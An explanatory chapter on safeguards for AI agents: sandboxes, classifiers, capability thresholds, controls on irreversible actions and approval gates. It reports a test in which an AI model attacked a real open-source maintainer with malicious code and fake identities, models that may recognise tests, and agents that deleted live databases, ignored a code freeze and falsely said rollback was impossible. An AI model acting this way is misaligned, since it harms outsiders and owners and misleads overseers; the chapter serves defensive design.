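Coding agents differ in what they restrict by default. In late 2025, Codex running on a user's own computer could change files only in the project folder and had no network access unless the user allowed more. Claude Code's sandbox was optional, and without it the agent relied mainly on permission prompts. With the sandbox on, Claude Code could change files only in the project folder but could still read most files on the computer, so protecting private files depended on the network limits. Both companies change these defaults often, so developers should check what a "sandboxed" agent can read, change and contact in the version they use.

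Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The agent needed to ask less often because more of its commands could do no harm outside the sandbox. The drop in prompts is good evidence that a sandbox makes an agent more convenient, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

The strength of the isolation matters too. A container, a common lightweight sandbox, shares the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core may let code escape the container. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and shares less with the host, so it is safer for code that nobody has read.

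### Command denylists and code scanning

A command denylist blocks particular commands, such as one that erases a whole disk. It takes little effort to set up and catches some mistakes before they do damage. However, it only checks which command the agent uses, and there are usually other ways to get the same result. If the list blocks the operating system's delete command, a script can still delete files with a function built into its programming language. A list of allowed commands is stricter, but it offers little protection if one of them can run arbitrary scripts.

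Code scanning examines a program for known problems before it runs. A scanner can find a password written into the code, a package with a published security flaw, or a database query that a malicious customer could alter. Scanning is especially valuable for code that will stay in use, because a flaw could give attackers a way in for years.

Scanning is less useful for a script that runs once. Suppose the support agent writes a script to refund twelve customers whose parcels were on a stolen van, but the script selects every order from that day. The code has no vulnerability, so a scanner would probably pass it. A sandbox without a payment key would stop the script from refunding anyone.

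### How developers test for exploitation skill

Most tests give the model a target and measure whether it can break in. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, so success is easy to score automatically. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent may have to work through many steps. Other tests use flaws in real software, so their results better indicate what the model could do outside the laboratory.

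Testers often switch off the developer's safety filters. A filter may cause the model to fail a test, and the score would then understate what an attacker who got around the filter could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore runs its cyber tests without these filters.

Capability thresholds specify which safeguards a developer must apply, given a model's test results. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for cyber skills. A model reaches "High" if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, and OpenAI then requires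 safeguards during development as well.

Anthropic ties results to safeguards less formally. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, summarises biological risk by named thresholds but reports cyber skills as test results. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. It also substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, which include ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a test on the Firefox browser. Anthropic widened the safety margin in the public version's filters in response to the stronger results.

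A formal threshold makes it harder for a company to release a dangerous model and decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable. But someone still has to judge whether test scores show that a model meets a criterion such as removing obstacles to large-scale attacks.

### Safeguards on skill

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose misuse classifiers block exchanges that could help an attacker. These classifiers are separate programs, usually other AI models, that check users' requests and the model's output. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The company kept both names for version 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

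The division exists because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. A security engineer may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a criminal could use the same exploit to break in. Strict classifiers obstruct the engineer. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless requests, although it reports fewer such errors than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also lets all users look for flaws in source code, which is ordinary work for software maintainers. Attackers can read open-source code too, so this choice gives up some protection to help defenders.

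Classifiers and vetting don't work well once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers. The developer can instead remove attack material from the training data, so the model learns less about hacking.

Removing material about software exploits from the training data probably has a limited effect on a model that is good at programming, because exploiting software takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging it. Someone with enough computing power could also train the published model on the removed material.

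For the most capable models, then, removal supplements other safeguards. It makes most sense for developers that publish their models' weights, because few other safeguards remain in place after release.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Vetted access depends on trusting the user. In July 2026, an AISI test showed that a trusted user can still lose control of the agent.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute compared a new cyber range with an existing one. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times in virtual machines isolated from its other systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

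In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It notes that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they were not 19 independent failures.

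The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The test had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the agents.

AISI identifies several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction.

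The agents were authorised to attack a simulated network, but they were able to reach real sites on the internet. The sandbox already allowed the connections Mythos 5 used, so the model didn't have to escape. Vetting couldn't have prevented this, because AISI was a legitimate user with no wish to harm anyone. Organisations that get a model with fewer safeguards therefore need tighter sandboxes than ordinary customers do.

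OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models in training or under test reached real outside systems. In OpenAI's case, agents did so through flaws in the only network route they were allowed (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). Any connection a sandbox permits therefore needs prompt security updates, particularly if the model inside is good at finding flaws.

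AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access. In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain.

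### Would an instruction have been enough?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI came close to testing whether the institute only needed to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. They returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, and a simulator without internet access produced the results of its actions.

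At that point, the model was working from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The explicit prohibition greatly reduced attacks but didn't stop them all. With only 25 runs, the true attack rate under the prohibition could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. An instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually put such limits, might work better than one in a summary. Even so, an instruction that fails this often can't replace blocking the connection.

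Asking the model whether an attack was acceptable would not have been a reliable safety check. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned separately, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, again with classifiers off. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined the reasons models gave for stopping before that point.

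| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
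| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was off limits. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests but almost never attempted an attack here, so greater hacking skill doesn't always lead to more unauthorised hacking.

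However, the newer Claude models' results may be too favourable. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the challenge was a test of their behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models have improved or have become better at recognising tests. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a network it took to be real.

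AISI also measured these rates with the cyber classifiers turned off, because they are designed to block this kind of activity (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Ordinary customers have this safeguard, which can restrain an agent acting on its own as well as a user with bad intentions. AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing, and a customer-support agent has little reason to attack anyone. For the shop, a faulty script or a prompt injection is much more likely to cause trouble.

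The same sandbox can limit all of these. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and this principle applies equally to an organization that runs code nobody has read.

### The support agent's scripts

The support agent mainly uses scripts to compare orders with the courier's delivery data. It needs very little access for this:

| What to limit | Rule | Reason |
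|---|---|---|
| Files | Software copies the ticket's order and delivery data into a new virtual machine, then discards the machine when the script ends | A script can't reach other customers' records |
| Network | The machine has no connections; a separate tool fetches the courier's data beforehand | A script can't send data out or act on outside systems |
| Credentials | The machine contains no database login or payment key | A script can't delete records or issue refunds |
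| Packages | Staff choose, scan and install a fixed set in advance | The agent can't install malicious software |
| Time and memory | Software stops any script that runs for more than 30 seconds or uses too much memory | A faulty script can't hold up other tickets |
| Output | The script returns only fixed fields, such as an order number and a delivery date | Hidden instructions in the data have little room to reach the model |
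| Model | The shop uses a publicly available model with its cyber classifiers on | Customer support doesn't require skill at hacking |

These rules stop scripts from directly erasing the customer database, the worst loss listed in the shop's register, and from paying refunds in bulk. A script can still calculate that 200 customers are owed money, but the agent has to request each payment through the refund tool, where the shop can apply separate limits.

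A command denylist would add little, because a script that deletes every file in the virtual machine destroys only copies. The ARC register's requirement to review all code before it runs is harder to skip, because it is a cardinal control. Under GovTech's comply-or-explain approach, the shop could explain that each script works on copies and leaves behind only a few fields of output. If staff want to run a useful script every night on the real database, they should review and scan it first.

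The sandbox doesn't check whether a script's answer is right. If the script reads a date in the wrong format, it may report that a delivered parcel is missing, and the agent may refund a customer who is owed nothing. Preventing the mistaken refund requires a check on the refund itself.

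## Controls for destructive and irreversible actions

When an agent issues refunds for a shop, how strictly they need to be checked depends mainly on whether the shop could get the money back. The agent can go ahead with actions that are easy to undo, because staff can correct its mistakes later, but a control on an irreversible action has to work before the action takes effect.

| Action | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
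|---|---|---|
| Delete data | Restore a copy, if one survives | Work that went wrong while the data was missing |
| Make a payment | Cancel it before it goes through, or ask the recipient to return it | Money the recipient keeps |
| Change infrastructure, such as servers or access settings | Reapply the old settings | Lost service, or anything an intruder did with the new access |
| File a legal document | Send a correction | The legal effect of the original |

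The twelve classes of Hsu and colleagues grade reversibility by the kind of action, but reversibility also depends on the system that carries out the action. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud host Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that until April 2026, customers who deleted a storage volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the same deletion took effect at once if a program requested it. An inventory should therefore record an action's reversibility for each route an agent could use to perform it.

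Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) defines recoverability as the chance of detecting a harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. Suppose the shop keeps deleted records for 48 hours, notices 60% of wrong deletions within that time and can restore 95% of those. Recoverability is then 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If keeping the records for 14 days raised detection to 95%, recoverability would rise to about 0.90 with the same restore software.

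### Small error rates over long runs

Even a reliable agent will probably do something harmful if it takes enough consequential steps. If each step has a chance p of being harmful and the steps are independent, the chance that all T steps are harmless is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T.

With p = 0.001 and T = 500, this is about 39%. These values are illustrative and were not measured on any agent.

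| Chance of harm per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

If a developer makes an agent ten times more reliable but lets it take ten times as many steps, the risk stays about the same. Doubling the number of steps less than doubles the chance of harm, because some runs contain several harmful actions. For example, going from 500 steps to 1,000 raises the chance from 39% to 63%. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but wrongly claim that doubling the steps more than doubles the chance of harm.

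An agent's steps are rarely independent, because the same model takes all of them, often using the same instructions and data, so one misreading can affect many steps. Suppose 99 runs in 100 are harmless, but in the other one a prompt injection gives every step a 0.1 chance of harm. The average is still 0.001 per step, and the chance that a 500-step run contains any harmful action falls from 39%, the figure for independent steps, to about 1%. But the bad run contains around 50 harmful actions. Such an agent needs a limit on total damage, because a long record of harmless runs is weak evidence of how bad the next failure could be.

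The cause of an error can also make it harder to repair. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.004 to 0.18 per step, cuts recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25 and lets the agent reach more. The average loss per customer session is $1,775, about twice the $838 obtained by multiplying the separate averages of each factor. The inputs are invented, so the amounts don't indicate real losses. But the mechanism is plausible, because an attacker who gets an agent to delete a database has good reason to delete the backups too.

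### Why logs and undo may not be enough

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, argue that some harms require a preventive boundary, which makes the action impossible for the agent. In plain terms, their argument has four premises:

- Some harmful actions are irreversible, and each costs at least an amount θ.
- In the worst attack scenario the organisation plans for, a session includes such an action with probability p*.
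- Review and undo can reduce other losses but have no effect on these.
- The organisation can bear an average loss of at most B across the worst 1% of sessions.

In their example, θ is $50,000, p* is about 0.0059 and B is $2,500. Out of 100,000 sessions, about 590 include an irreversible action, and the worst 1% is 1,000 sessions. Suppose review and undo work perfectly on everything else, so that all other losses are zero. The 590 irreversible losses all fall within the worst 1,000 sessions and cost at least 590 × $50,000 = $29.5 million. The average loss across those 1,000 sessions is therefore at least $29,500, almost twelve times the $2,500 the organisation can bear.

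More review or undo cannot lower this figure, because the third premise rules it out. The organisation has to make the irreversible actions themselves rarer by putting them out of the agent's reach. In general, prevention is necessary whenever

θ × min(1, p*/0.01) > B,

where 0.01 is the share of sessions that count as the worst.

The derivation is valid, but its conclusion depends mainly on the third premise. That premise holds for logs, which only record what happened, and for undo, because irreversible actions by definition can't be undone. It does not hold for every kind of review, because a person who sees a payment before it goes out can stop it. Nagaraj and Lee accept this. If review blocks a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls to (1 − q) times its earlier value.

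In the example, review would have to stop about 92% of irreversible actions to meet the limit. Many of the simulated losses are far above $50,000, and accounting for them raises the required share to more than 98%, if review catches large and small losses equally well. Human reviewers may not be able to stop such a high share of these actions.

The fourth premise has a different weakness, because an average can stay within its limit even when it includes a loss that would ruin the organisation. An action that costs $5 million but happens in one session per million adds only $500 to the average across the worst 1% of sessions, which is within the limit even if losing $5 million would bankrupt the firm. The organisation therefore also needs a limit on how often such a loss may happen, based on the number of sessions it runs. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that a chance of 6.6 in 10,000 per session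 would mean about 660 irreversible losses a year at a million sessions.

The argument is a good reason not to rely on logs and undo, but it does not rule out checks before the action. The design rule that Nagaraj and Lee draw from it allows such checks, because an organisation can either withhold the permission or send the action through a separate system that involves no agent and has its own authorisation. A person may still approve the action there, but the agent cannot skip the step.

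### Keeping deletions recoverable

Soft deletion lets an agent handle deletion requests without being able to erase records permanently. The agent's command only hides a record, and separate software erases it after a waiting period. Versioning similarly protects against overwriting by saving the old version of a file or record each time the agent changes it. Neither control helps if the agent also has permission to erase hidden records or old versions.

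Backups protect against larger failures, such as the loss of a whole storage system. They should be kept in a separate account whose credentials the agent cannot find, or one bad command may delete both the data and the backups. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's orders. Point-in-time recovery avoids most of this loss by recording changes continuously, so the owner can restore the data to its state just before a deletion. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of a common database, recommends practising a restore, because a backup that nobody has restored is unverified.

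Restoring a database can also destroy data. According to Replit's documentation, a point-in-time restore on the app-building platform replaces the live database, and the owner cannot then move forward to a later point, so any orders placed after the chosen time are lost. Replit lets owners inspect the old data in a read-only view before restoring. An agent that is not allowed to erase data permanently should not be able to start a restore.

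A staging environment lets the agent make its mistakes on a copy, as long as nothing inside it, such as a saved password, gives access to the live system. Railway can also collect infrastructure changes into a list that a person reviews before any take effect.

Delayed execution holds an action for a fixed time so that someone can cancel it. The software should notify a person who would recognise a mistake, such as the customer whose records are about to be deleted. Legal filings are harder to correct, so the agent should only draft them, and a person should submit them with their own login.

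### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

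The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but it worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature covering database changes.

The main missing control was a separate live database. Replit used one database for both testing and real data, so commands the agent ran during development reached real records. With two databases, the same commands would have wiped only test data. Replit says it began separating development and live databases within days, and that the agent's sessions now connect to the development database.

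The code freeze was also only an instruction. An enforced freeze would have removed the agent's permission to write to the database. Replit announced a planning-only mode in response, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze.

Lemkin got his data back because a recoverable copy existed, but the agent's false answer could easily have stopped him from looking for it. Anyone who runs an agent should have recovery instructions that don't depend on asking the agent.

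### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how it lost its live database on 24 April 2026:

1. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment when it found that some credentials did not match.
2. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.
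3. It looked for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains.
4. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the live volume. This took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so these seemed to be gone too, and PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

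Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate offsite copies in case of disasters, and these probably made the recovery possible.

| Missing control | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| A token that could only manage domains | Railway would have refused the request |
| A waiting period for deletions that programs request | Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes, could have cancelled the deletion |
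| A recent backup outside the volume, which PocketOS could restore itself | The rental firms would have lost hours of bookings at first, not three months |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have created a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but Railway did not make the choice obvious. Limiting the token to staging would have prevented the deletion. However, an environment limit does not restrict what a token can do within that environment, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

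Another Railway customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletions requested by programs were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave such deletions the same 48-hour waiting period as deletions on its website and also delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane also blames Cursor, because the agent had been given written rules against destructive actions. The rule the agent quoted afterwards covers commands for managing code, not for deleting storage. Even a better-worded rule would have worked only if the model followed it, whereas a token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion either way.

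### Limiting and separating payments

The shop can restore a deleted record by itself, but it may need the recipient's help to recover a payment. Payment controls therefore limit the size of the loss and add checks before the money moves.

A spending limit caps losses whatever their cause. If software limits the agent to £50 per refund and £500 per day, the agent can lose at most £500 in a day, whether it misreads orders or follows a prompt injection. The £50 limit should apply to the total refunded on each order, or the agent could split a £200 refund into four £50 refunds.

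Khoo and colleagues recommend, as a standard control, that agents only propose transactions and that a separate controller carries them out. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. The agent sends the controller an order number, an amount and a reason.
2. The controller, ordinary software that alone holds the payment key, looks up the order itself.
3. It checks that the customer paid at least that much, that no earlier refund covers the same item, and that the payment is within the limits.
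4. It pays only to the card or account that the customer originally used.
5. It gives each claim a unique number, so a repeated request doesn't pay twice.

An injection in a ticket cannot change the controller's rules, because the controller never interprets the ticket. But it can't detect whether a customer is lying about a missing parcel. Fraud detection, which Khoo and colleagues list as a best practice, could flag a customer who has reported three missing parcels in a month.

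### The support agent's refunds and deletions

The shop can combine these controls as follows. The limits are invented, and a real shop would set them a little above its normal refunds.

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund up to £50 per order | The controller checks the courier's own tracking record, then waits 24 hours before paying | A script that misreads a delivery date can't trigger a payment, and staff have time to cancel |
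| Refund above £50 per order | A member of staff decides and releases the payment with their own login | The agent can't make a large payment |
| All automatic refunds | The controller stops at £500 a day or £8,000 a month | Repeated errors have a maximum cost |
| Request a deletion | The tool accepts one customer number, after that customer has logged in again, and software writes the database command | The agent can't empty the whole table by leaving out the number |
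| Start a deletion | Software checks for open refunds, hides the record for 14 days and emails the customer, who can log in to cancel | The customer is likely to notice a mistake |
| Erase permanently | A separate program does this after 14 days, with a login the agent doesn't have | The agent can't take the irreversible step |
| Back up the database | Software makes daily copies in a separate account and erases each after 30 days | The agent can't delete the backups, and the shop doesn't keep erased customers' data indefinitely |

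The ARC register recommends that a person approve destructive changes. Here, the customer's fresh login and the chance to cancel largely replace staff approval. This adaptation is reasonable because the customer knows best whether she asked for the deletion.

With these settings, a customer's data takes up to 44 days to disappear completely, because it stays hidden for 14 days and the last backup expires 30 days later. The shop has to tell customers this and check that the law allows it. If staff restore an old backup, erased records will reappear, so the shop should keep a list of the erased customers' numbers and erase their records again.

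Small fraudulent refunds can still get through. With only the daily limit, fraudsters who kept every claim under £50 could take up to £182,500 a year. The monthly limit reduces this to £96,000, which is still enough to justify regularly comparing refunds with the parcels the courier confirms it lost.

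## Approval gates and how well people use them

The support agent can't pay a refund above £50 until a staff member approves it, but this protects the shop only if that person notices when a refund is wrong. The refund rule is an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Gates are easy to add, but people often approve requests they have barely read.

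### How a gate decides

Asking a person about every action would overwhelm them, so a gate applies fixed rules first. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe three stages:

1. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally.
2. Allow rules let low-risk actions go ahead without asking anyone.
3. A person decides on whatever is left.

The software checks deny rules first so that a broad allow rule can't override them. Suppose the shop allows all emails to existing customers but denies any email that contains another customer's data. The software blocks an email that matches both rules. If it checked the allow rules first, it would send the email.

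For the support agent, the rules might look like this:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Deny | Refund a card the customer didn't pay with; email an address taken from a ticket; erase records permanently |
| Allow | Open the record of the customer who sent the ticket; send a parcel update from a template; refund up to £50 when the courier confirms the loss |
| Ask staff | Refund more than £50; send an email with free text; answer a ticket that involves two customers |

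The gate also needs a rule for when the reviewer can't be reached. IMDA recommends denying the action by default, so a £180 refund requested at 3 a.m. should wait until morning.

Nobody should be able to weaken an approval gate through the material the agent works on. For example, a software project can include a settings file for Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if the settings in that file would turn off permission checks, the session starts in manual mode instead. Otherwise, someone could publish a malicious project that disabled the gate for anyone who opened it.

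### What should trigger a gate

Huang and Zhou classify actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. IMDA adds unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price. Together these suggest four triggers for the shop:

| Trigger | Example |
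|---|---|
| Impact | An email that accepts blame for an injury |
| Irreversibility | A payment that the shop can't cancel |
| Amount | A refund above £50 |
| Departure from the plan | A request to delete records during a ticket about a missing parcel |

The last trigger requires the software to have a baseline for what is normal for the task. IMDA's example is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

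More developers say they interrupt coding agents for departing from the task than for running dangerous commands, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 users. Of these, 65% said they interrupt because the agent has misunderstood the task, 51% because it has changed more than they requested, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command. A gate that reacts only to dangerous-looking commands would therefore miss the most common reasons developers gave for interrupting. Most (57%) wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous.

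### What the reviewer needs to see

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, because reviewers struggle to interpret long logs. It describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complex commands in ordinary language. For a database backup, the explanation states where the copy will go and that the original will not change.

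An explanation helps only if it is accurate. If the agent has misread an order or followed a prompt injection, its own account of the refund may be wrong too. The shop's software should therefore take the facts from their sources. For a £180 refund, the screen could show:

- what the customer paid and any earlier refunds, from the shop's database
- the delivery status, from the courier
- where the money will go, and whether staff can still cancel it after approval
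- which rule sent the request to staff
- the agent's reason, labelled as the agent's own claim.

How reviewers can respond also matters. A reviewer can simply accept or reject a refund, but may prefer to edit a draft email. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests. One had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach. In the shop, staff who reject a refund for a false claim should also be able to close the claim, so that the agent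 doesn't send a free replacement instead.

### How developers describe their own habits

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve seven types of agent action without close review. The types include running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing live systems.

| Group | Often approve at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| All developers | 64% |
| Those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
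| Other developers | 67% |
| Those aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% |
| Those not aware of any | 43% |

The small difference between careful code reviewers and the rest could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code differs from approving actions because finished code stays available for inspection, while a developer approving a command must predict what it will do, often in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes did look more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

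The result for incident awareness is more surprising. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which is evidence against the explanation that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who know about incidents may instead watch the agent as it works rather than study each request. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

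Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate with closer checks. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with scrutiny of the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy tended to approve more often without close review. More autonomy was also not associated with using more safeguards. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no systematic way to find a bad approval afterwards.

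Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, compared with about 2% for differences between kinds of work. A company that lets each employee choose their own permission settings may therefore get approval gates that reflect personal habit more than risk.

The 61% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes developers who often approve only one of the seven types without close review. For each type, between 21% and 36% of all developers did so. A quick approval can also be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. The sample was not representative, and developers answered from memory.

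Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey that asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Checking selectively would be a sensible way to save effort if people could reliably recognise dangerous requests.

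Usage records also show people moving away from approving each action. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new Claude Code users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting may work well when the agent is editing code that someone can restore, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

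### How many dangerous requests people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured approvals directly. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

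They refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Part of the problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even early on, they approved roughly five out of six, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them reliable. They may also have had automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it.

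The result probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no data or money at stake. It also comes from the company that makes auto mode. Even so, the gap is so large that a developer would need good evidence before relying on ordinary permission prompts to stop rare, dangerous actions.

Having a person check the same prompts as auto mode may add little. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. In the example from Nagaraj and Lee, review had to stop about 92% of irreversible actions to keep losses within the limit. The testers and auto mode together would have stopped just under 90%.

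Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's real permission prompts. This is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people make poor decisions in the middle of a task, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. These, which Yan calls overreach, included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

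One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had decided which actions could run and which needed a person's approval. People in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
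|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

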